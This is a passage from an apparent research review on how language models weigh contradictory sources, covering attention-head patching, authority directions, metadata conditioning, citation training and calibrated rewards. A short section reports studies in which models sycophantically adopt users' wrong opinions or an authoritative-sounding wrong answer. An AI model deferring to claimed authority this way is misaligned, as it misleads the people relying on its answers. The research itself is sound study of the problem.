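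The causal test used cases in which the mixed model gave the second answer, such as Ohfgrgr, and copied in attention activity from the clean model's run on the same prompt. It copied either the best single layer or 30 heads, chosen separately for each case from the whole network. The table shows how often the answer changed to the first one. The real facts came from DynamicQA, the dataset of static, changing and disputed facts.

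| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best single layer to copy was always among the last few. Copying thirty heads selected from several layers worked better than copying any one layer, which contains about the same number of heads. Copying only the five strongest heads in a layer worked worse than copying the whole layer, which suggests that many heads contribute to the decision.

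Real facts were harder to change. These subjects had probably appeared in the models' pretraining data, so even the "clean" version may have learned both answers. The researchers also scored the two settings differently, checking only the first token of an invented name but the whole of a real answer. Part of the gap between the two settings may therefore be an artefact.

If a model had a general mechanism for resolving contradictions, some attention heads should matter in most cases. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases and found between 5 and 27 per model. Patching these heads changed 5–52% of the answers about invented people and 3–29% of those about real facts, well below the rates for heads chosen separately for each case. They infer that separate pathways retrieve the two universities and that the stronger signal determines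 the answer. Their search was coarse, and they did not intervene on feed-forward blocks, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

If they are right, the answer depends on how strongly the prompt activates each university, and no part of the network compares the two biographies as evidence. That would fit the even probabilities and the sensitivity to wording. But these biographies were not marked with their sources, so training did not reward such a comparison.

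### Memory heads and context heads

Earlier work on contradictions between the prompt and memory had suggested that more clearly separate parts of the network handle each source. Jin and colleagues told models that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. In the later layers they found memory heads, which retrieved Paris from the weights, and context heads, which copied Rome from the prompt. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing memory heads raised the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

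The labels given to heads depend on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by their effect when a single false sentence contradicted memory. When they measured the top four context heads again with a coherent false passage, two had the opposite effect. One head's effect on the prompt's answer went from +13 percentage points to −17. What a head does also depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing more heads at once can work less well. Intervening on the best three heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 24%, but intervening on ten raised it only to 14%.

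Li, Chen and Tong run the model twice. They record the outputs of selected attention heads in an unaltered first run, then add scaled copies of those outputs in the second. When Pham and colleagues used this method on their contradictory biographies, it changed 84–99% of the answers about invented people and 48–78% of those about real facts.

Memory heads also don't seem to distinguish false statements from true ones. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, re-examined heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B that earlier studies had credited with favouring facts. Strengthening these heads suppressed the copying of correct statements as well as false ones. The heads apparently suppress repetition of the prompt in general, which helps only when the prompt is wrong. Their effect also varied with the subject of the question.

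*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Suppressing five context heads made the base models follow a false sentence less often, by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random late heads had almost no effect. Instruction tuning kept mostly the same heads but changed how strongly they acted, and only two or three heads per model family switched roles.

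The base models followed a bare false sentence 65–87% of the time, and the tuned models 22–37% of the time. When the same false claim was expanded into a coherent passage, both kinds of model followed it at least 88% of the time. The passage added no independent evidence, but it removed nearly all of the resistance that the tuned models had gained.

### A signal for authority

To weigh the prompt by its source, as a Bayesian would, a network would need some internal quantity that rises with the source's credibility and affects the answer.

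Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained models to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context". They found a single direction in one layer's internal state, meaning a fixed pattern of change across its numbers. Moving the state along that direction made the model follow either the prompt or its memory, even in versions without the special training. But this result doesn't show that the model uses the direction to choose between sources when nobody alters its state.

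Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this for stated authority. They kept a false claim fixed and varied its presentation, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". To find the authority direction $s$, they compared average states for the two presentations in prompts whose claims were true, so that there was no conflict to resolve. In the conflict prompts, they then exchanged only the component along that direction:

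$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

Here $h_L$ is the state for the rumour, and $z_L$ and $z_H$ are how far the states for the rumour and the confident claim lie along $s$. The edit gives the rumour the amount of "authority" that the confident claim naturally has and changes nothing else. The reverse edit was also made, and both were repeated across eight layers.

The measure adds the effects of the two edits, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. By this measure, the exchange reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. On average, one edit moved the models about 34%, 28% and 15% of the way to a complete change in behaviour, respectively. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore contributes to the choice, but other parts of the state account for most of the effect.

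The direction also worked across several kinds of cue, including the credibility of a named source, cited evidence and consensus, but it transferred poorly to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colours scored 9% on the same scale, against 57% for one learned from materials. Values taken from colour prompts worked when inserted along the materials direction, but an average value worked about as well as an individual one. A coarse high-or-low setting could explain this, so the result doesn't show that the models track degrees of reliability.

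Other studies disagree about whether models represent authority. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) concluded that they don't, because models agreed with users' wrong opinions whatever expertise the users claimed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that models clearly ranked sources by authority when a suggested answer came after a medical question instead of before it. A wrong answer from a board-certified physician misled models much more than the same answer from a first-year student. In the logit lens, the physician's answer overtook the correct one at a particular late layer.

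Joswin and colleagues reproduced 63–82% of these changes by adding the difference the hint had made on the same question. An authority vector averaged over questions had a negligible effect. They conclude there is no general "trust more" direction, which seems to contradict Shih and colleagues. But Joswin and colleagues made one edit, at the layer where the hinted answer was already taking over, whereas Shih and colleagues made repeated edits starting much earlier. Averaging over questions would also blur information about which letter was hinted, and that information may account for much of the success of the question-specific vectors.

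### Readable information and used information

A probe may accurately detect authority in a network even when that signal has little effect on the answer. Shih and colleagues found such a case with facts about states and countries. A direction learned from one set of facts ranked a high-authority prompt above a low-authority one at least 99.5% of the time in the other set. But exchanging values along that direction at any single layer closed at most 4% of the gap in behaviour. Repeated edits might have done more, as they did with colours, so this result doesn't prove that the signal has no effect.

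Liao and Cao (2026) found the same distinction in *Brand-as-Memory*, a study of newspapers' reputations. They gave image-reading models the same article under different mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a probe could separate four reputable outlets from four less reputable ones at every layer, including the first, probably by recognising the names. Patching had almost no effect until layer 19. The reputation that affected the judgement therefore formed much later than the information that identified the newspaper.

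Information can also become unreadable when a task gets more complicated. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models reports with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. When two 32-billion-parameter models read a report alone, probes trained on one subject could usually tell valid from invalid statistics in another, with an average score of about 0.87, where chance is 0.5. When the models combined four sources, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. In the behavioural tests, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. This resembles the way models adopted puzzle solutions they had judged invalid, but here the models may fail to use a check because they lack a usable signal.

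### Whether a fact keeps its source

Liao and Cao show that weights can store a newspaper's reputation. Their model's credibility scores for the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, although it overrated the *Daily Mail*. But the model was given each outlet's name. If a prompt names neither source for the two biographies of Niels Cavalli, a model would have to retrieve which source gave which university before it could weigh them by source.

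Some evidence suggests that weights can hold details of how a model learned a fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on six sets of aliases in order, then on all six mixed together for another 30 passes. A probe could still tell the first set from the last 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the mixed training did not reward the distinction. The evidence about sources is weaker. In the earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, a probe could recover a definition's tag only with an unusual word order, and the researchers did not test whether changing the signal the probe detected would change the model's answer.

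None of these experiments combines contradictory training texts, source labels and a causal test. Researchers could do so by training the Cavalli models on biographies labeled with a newspaper's name, with one newspaper right more often about other people. They could then ask for Cavalli's university without naming a newspaper and check whether the model's internal state encodes which newspaper each answer came from. If it does, they could swap the signals for the two newspapers while leaving the universities unchanged. A model that weighs learned claims by their source should then change its answer.

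## Training that could make the weighing principled

Labeling every training text with its source's name may not teach a model which sources to trust. The label mainly helps the model predict what each source will write, and the model can do that perfectly without learning which source is right.

Suppose two newspapers, the *Herald* and the *Courier*, have written about the same 1,000 bridges and name different engineers as the designer of each one. For every bridge, one of the two newspapers is right. If nothing in the articles shows which newspaper they came from, the lowest average loss on the designer's name is 0.69. If each article starts with the newspaper's name, a model that has memorised both sets of claims can assign 100% probability to the engineer that newspaper names, and the loss falls to zero. The training text is identical whether the *Courier* is right about all the bridges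 or none of them, so the trained model is identical too.

The trouble appears when someone asks about a bridge without naming a newspaper. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a general formula for the prediction of a model trained on two kinds of source. Applied to the two newspapers, it becomes

$$P(w \mid x) = P(H \mid x)\,P(w \mid x, H) + P(C \mid x)\,P(w \mid x, C)$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $H$ and $C$ stand for the *Herald* and the *Courier*. $P(H \mid x)$ is the probability that the *Herald* wrote the text so far, not the probability that the *Herald* is right. If the *Herald*'s articles are nine times as common as the *Courier*'s and the question contains no other clue, the *Herald*'s engineer gets a probability of 90%. If the *Herald* is right 60% of the time and the *Courier* 90%, that engineer should get 14%.

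Trusting the more reliable source starts to lower the loss when the model has to predict text that depends on the truth. Suppose the training text also includes records from a city archive, which always name the true designer. When the newspapers disagree, the record names the *Courier*'s engineer six times out of seven. A model trained on both articles but not yet on the record has an expected loss of 0.69 on the name if it treats the papers equally, and 0.41 if it gives the *Courier*'s engineer a probability of six in seven. The gain disappears once the model has memorised the record. It also depends on the archive being accurate and independent of both papers. In the experiments on implicit meta-learning, the question-answer pairs served the same purpose as the archive.

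### Web addresses in pretraining

An early argument for marking pretraining text by source came from experiments with invented biographies. In the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of useful and "junk" biographies. The useful ones made up one eighth of the text and described people whose details the models were supposed to learn, with each detail repeated 100 times. The junk made up the rest and was drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. Adding the junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, it fell only by a factor of 2.

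They compare the token to a web domain and conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge. But the useful biographies were no truer than the junk, and the two never contradicted each other. The useful ones differed in that they were repeated, which made them worth memorising. A propaganda site that repeated its claims 100 times would have the same advantage.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that puts each page's real web domain above its text for the first 90% of training and calculates the loss only on the text. The last 10% of training uses pages without domains, so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240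 billion.

Gao and colleagues then changed the marks to find out what the model was using.

| Mark above each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Only the ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |

Random strings worked as well as names like Wikipedia, so the model didn't need to recognise the names. It could still have learned which sources were reliable, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were random strings too. But the topic helped almost as much as the domain, even though a topic doesn't identify the writer, so grouping similar pages may be enough to explain the gain. Gao and colleagues offer two untested explanations: the model may learn more from useful groups, or it may just organise the text better without learning anything about each group's quality.

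Starting a prompt with a web address can also change how the trained model answers. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, 53.6% with that of the forum 4chan and 54.7% with no address. As the two-newspaper example suggests, the model can answer as either kind of source would, but the user has to know which one to ask for.

Later experiments found that the benefit depends on what information is added to the pages and how the model is tested. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on pages selected for educational value. A model trained with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the fully trained models scored 46.9 and 46.7, a negligible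 difference. Topic labels and scores for educational quality didn't speed up training, and adding the quality score to the address removed the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that the quality score, which might seem the closest of these marks to a reliability rating, did help when it was not rounded to a whole number. With the unrounded score, the model reached the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens, as it had with the address. Topic labels likewise had an effect only when they were detailed. The precision of a mark therefore seems to matter more than whether it concerns quality. A full address is also precise about content, because the part after the domain often summarises the page and so reveals some of the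 words the model is about to predict.

Developers have begun to use such labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large released model whose pretraining text was labeled by content type, language, domain and source. The stated reasons are that the labels speed up learning and make the text easier to predict. Neither benefit is evidence that the model trusts sources in proportion to their reliability, since a model can learn two newspapers' conflicting claims faster without learning which newspaper is more reliable.

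*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) provides the best evidence that a label can affect truthfulness. Li and colleagues labelled each document with its type of source, its type of content and how long its information was likely to stay valid, then continued training the MeCo model on the labelled documents. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model scored 40.4% when the prompt was labelled as an official FAQ, 36.6% with no label and 34.8% when it was labelled as personal opinions on X. They conclude that the model had learned how types of source correlate with factual reliability.

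That may be so, but the labels changed the type of content along with the source, and a list of questions and answers is also the format most like the test. Leaving source types out of the training labels lowered the average over ten tests only from 53.48 to 53.43. Without a label in the prompt, the score on TruthfulQA was hardly better than the starting model's 36.3%, so someone who simply asks a question gets almost none of the benefit.

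### Training a model to cite

A model can weigh two remembered claims by source only if it can recall where each came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to do this. They wrote 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people, each with an identifier. After continued pretraining on all the documents, they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of them and name the document that supported each answer. They then tested whether it could cite the documents in the other half.

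Whether the model could cite its sources depended on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of the document, the model could answer questions but couldn't cite the documents held out for the test. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. Putting the identifier at the end also worked if the model first recited the rest of the document. This is nearly the reverse of the finding for reliability tags, which had to come before a fact to affect how the model learned it. A model that cites has to get from a fact to its source, so training has to include predicting the source once the fact has been given. A developer who wants a model to cite sources and also to learn from them according to their reliability may need to put marks both before and after the facts.

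In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and documents new to the model. They used document titles as identifiers and generated extra training questions that went from a title to its facts and from facts to their title. This raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only adding the title at the end.

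A model can get a better citation score without getting better at judging between conflicting sources. Huang and colleagues check whether the cited document supports the answer or is the expected one, so a false claim with an accurate citation gets full marks. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in only one document, so their model never had to choose between sources. Citation training would help a model weigh sources if it also taught the model to cite the documents that contradict its answer. If asked about Niels Cavalli, the model could then cite one newspaper for each university and compare the two newspapers' records.

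### Training on credibility labels

Other researchers tell the model how reliable each source is and train it to use that information. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples in which every document in the prompt was labelled as high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the right answers and had it write explanations that referred to the labels, and the models learned to produce such explanations.

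They tested the models on news questions for which half to three quarters of the articles were fake. Given the labels but no special training, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 31.5%, while a Mistral model trained with their method scored 61.3%. The training clearly taught the model to follow the labels, which was always right in this test because every fake was labeled "low" and every genuine article came from a reputable outlet. Real labels are sometimes wrong, and the test didn't show whether the model would reject a document labeled "high" if there were strong evidence against it.

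The labels also mix up different things. In the training examples they measured only how relevant a document was to the question. For the tests, Pan and colleagues define credibility as

$$\min\left(\max\left(R - \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor,\, 1\right),\, S\right)$$

where $R$ is relevance and $S$ is the reliability of the source, both on three levels, $T$ is the document's age and $\tau$ is the age at which it loses a level. Under this formula, a newspaper report from the day a bridge opened would count as less credible with every passing period, although its age is no reason to doubt the date. A Bayesian needs relevance, age and reliability separately. Three levels are also too coarse to settle whether six "medium" reports outweigh one "high" one.

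### Who decides what is reliable

Someone has to assign the labels, and ordinary readers aren't very good at it. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, asked people to rate the sources of contradictory web pages. The raters considered misleading sources trustworthy 69.8% of the time when the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged those sources as unreliable.

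Language models can label far more text, but their labels are uncertain too. Li and colleagues compared their labelling model with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 and found an average agreement of 81.8% on the type of source. They warn that their model may misclassify text from underrepresented groups. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers raised the score on TruthfulQA only from 85.03 to 85.19.

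It's also possible to estimate credibility without labels, from how much sources agree, as *CrEst* (2025) does with the documents in a prompt. The paper acknowledges that this can fail when most of those documents are unreliable. Coordinated liars exploit the same weakness in Dawid and Skene's method.

Even expert ratings help only if the model uses them well. Ge and colleagues tested different ways of giving three models the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Adding a description of each source to the prompt raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 71.4% to 73.2%, while ranking passages partly by a credibility score lowered it to about 68%. They explain that a credible source may not have the most relevant evidence, that a single number loses much of what the description contained, and that removing low-rated pages can remove evidence the model needs for comparison.

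The most serious objection to fixed labels is that they would entrench institutions' errors. If a health agency has been right about 95 of 100 checked statements, the earlier rule (one more than the number of correct statements, divided by one more than the number of mistakes) gives its reports a likelihood ratio of 96/6, or 16. If the agency is wrong about how a disease spreads, outweighing it takes seven independent researchers, each right 60% of the time. With only six, a model trained on the label would still favor the agency's claim, and text written with that model's help might then repeat the mistake.

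The best reply is to score reliability by topic and keep revising the scores, much as Fricker wanted to judge a friend's taste in music and in politics separately. If the agency has been right about only six of ten checked statements on how diseases spread, its ratio on that topic is 7/5, or 1.4, and one such researcher slightly outweighs it.

This reply is sound if the checks come from outside the agency, such as later measurements or repeated studies. If statements count as correct whenever they agree with the agency, its score will stay perfect. Ten statements are also a small sample, so a narrow topic gives a noisy score and a broad one hides the weakness. The scores are easy to revise only while they are outside the model. Once a developer has trained a label into the weights, changing it takes more training, which may leave traces of the old judgement. It seems better to train models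 on neutral source names, teach them to use a reliability figure, and keep the figures in a table that people can inspect and correct.

### What deduplication throws away

Developers already remove duplicate pages from training text, usually for efficiency and quality, but this also keeps a report from gaining weight as evidence just because it was copied. However, a short factual statement can look like a copy when it isn't. If three people independently look up the year a bridge opened, all three may write that it opened in 1932.

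The table assumes that each original report is right 60% of the time, that there are two possible answers, and that the software removes only texts with matching wording.

| Texts supporting 1932 | Correct likelihood ratio | Texts left after deduplication | Ratio if each remaining text counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical copies of one report | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three independent reports in identical words | 3.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
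| One report and two reworded copies | 1.5 | 3 | 3.4 |

Deduplication gets the first case right, but it discards two confirmations in the second and misses both copies in the third. Better software would catch more reworded copies, but comparing wording or content cannot distinguish people who share a source from people who found the same fact independently.

Removing the copies also removes evidence about the sources. Dong and colleagues detected copying from shared mistakes, but a corpus with only one version of each text no longer shows which sources shared a mistake. It also loses the evidence that reprinting provides when editors reprint true stories more often than false ones. Before deleting the copies, a developer could record the links between them and note on the remaining page how many outlets reprinted it and how many appear to have reported separately. Some of this information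 already exists for the open collections Dolma and RedPajama, which, according to Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, were released with quality signals, detailed metadata and identifiers for duplicates.

Such a note would let a model distinguish ten copies of one report from ten independent reports, but the tests with notes on shared origin showed that having this information doesn't make a model use it. Keeping one report per chain and fine-tuning against repetition bias both reduced double counting, but neither method rewards a model for adding up independent confirmations correctly.

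### Rewards for the right answer and the right probability

A reward could make the weighing principled if it depended on both the truth and the model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts the usual reward in reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic loss, scores the probability that the model reports, and the model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

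If the evidence makes A 57% likely, a model that reports 57% has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.68, while one that reports 99% has an expected loss of 1.99. A reward for correct answers does not depend on the reported probability, and choosing A every time maximizes the expected reward.

Pretraining already uses a suitable scoring rule, the logarithmic loss, but applies it to predictions of the next word, which produces calibrated beliefs about what texts say. Applying the same rule to verified answers would reward calibrated beliefs about what is true.

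Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, show what a right-or-wrong reward does to a model that starts out well calibrated. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but 5% of chests have changed, and only a hammer opens those. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

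$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

On the last attempt, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice when $\pi$ exceeds about 44%. The scripted player that produced the training games chose the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$, and the models learned to choose it with almost exactly the same probability. Reinforcement learning that rewarded getting out of the room then changed their choices.

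| Failures with the key | Exact probability that the chest has changed | Hammer, before reinforcement learning | Hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Two | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The models became better players, closing 74–95% of the gap to the best possible reward, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence. The models could match it before because the player in their training text was a Bayesian, an example that text by ordinary authors doesn't provide.

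Reinforcement learning also failed when the right choice was rare. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the timely switch to the hammer less common in the training games. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and the models used the hammer even less than before. Their method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so it can teach the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. A run needed about 35 such groups for an even chance of success. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

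A similar difficulty could arise with testimony. If a model nearly always repeats a much-copied falsehood, it will seldom give the one reliable source's answer, so there will be few correct answers to reward. Supervised training on verified answers avoids this because it raises the probability of the correct answer even if the model would never have written it. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026), which uses a logarithmic score as a reward, also notes that a belief with a small probability rarely appears in a model's own samples.

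The choice of training examples matters as much as the scoring rule. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for following any supplied passage teaches something different from rewarding it for rejecting misleading ones. It proposes pairing each question separately with a true update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, and varying the source's authority independently of how persuasively the passage is written. A model trained on only one of these cases could learn to always follow the passage or always ignore it.

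### A test with an exact answer

Calibrated trust is hard to measure on real text because nobody knows the true reliability of every source or who copied whom. An invented corpus would solve this. A program could make up several thousand facts with two possible answers each, along with a large number of sources. It would draw each source's reliability uniformly from 0 to 100% and write each report as a separate document naming its source. For most facts, an archive document would state the truth, which would give every source a track record. For the rest, the corpus would contain only conflicting reports. Some sources would reprint another's report and say so.

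Under these rules, a source with $m$ correct reports and $k$ wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of exactly $(m+1)/(k+1)$ if it reports on only one unresolved fact. If it reported on more, its agreement with other sources would give further evidence about its reliability. Suppose a source that was right 9 times out of 10 reports A, and sources that were each right 6 times out of 10 report B. The source reporting A has a ratio of 5, and each source reporting B has a ratio of 1.4.

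| Reports of B | Exact probability of A | If the model ignores copying | Under frequency matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| One, with two copies | 78% | 65% | 25% |
| Five independent | 48% | 48% | 17% |
| One, with four copies | 78% | 48% | 17% |

No simple habit gets all four rows right. Always following the best source would fail on the third, and always discounting agreement would fail on the first and third. If the exact probability is $\pi$ and the model's is $q$, the score is the extra logarithmic loss that the model can expect:

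$$\pi \log\frac{\pi}{q} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-q}$$

It is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi$. In the last row, ignoring the copying costs 0.19 and frequency matching costs 0.91.

The researchers would train a model on the whole corpus, then fine-tune it to answer questions about resolved facts reported by one set of sources. They would test it on unresolved facts reported by other sources, whose names never appeared in the fine-tuning. None of the questions would mention a source. To do well, the model would have to recall the new sources' records and combine them, since fine-tuning couldn't have taught it to favour their names. If the researchers repeated the experiment with the records of good and bad sources swapped, the sources' influence should reverse. Giving another copy of the model the same documents in its prompt would show whether any failure came from recalling the evidence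 or from weighing it.

Researchers have tried most of the parts separately.

| Part of the test | Closest experiment | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A training corpus with an exact posterior | Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Named sources and copying |
| Source marks with a track record, in separate documents | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | New sources, copying and an exact posterior |
| Recall of where a fact came from | Khalifa and colleagues | Contradictory documents |
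| An exact posterior for dependent reports | Shao and colleagues | Evidence learned in training |

In related work, *MAPLE* (2026) trained models on news with and without its web address and country, then tested them with and without those details in the prompt. This separates the effect of the details during training from their effect in the prompt. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measures how models respond to signs of reliability and independence in a prompt, and cautions that a model that responds to these signs isn't necessarily correct.

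None of these experiments trains a model on documents that contain contradictory reports and copying between sources, then compares its answers with the exact posterior for sources it wasn't fine-tuned on. A first version could take little compute, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' main models had only 10.7 million parameters. A harder version would leave out the lines that announce a reprint, so the model would have to infer the copying from mistakes that sources share across many documents.
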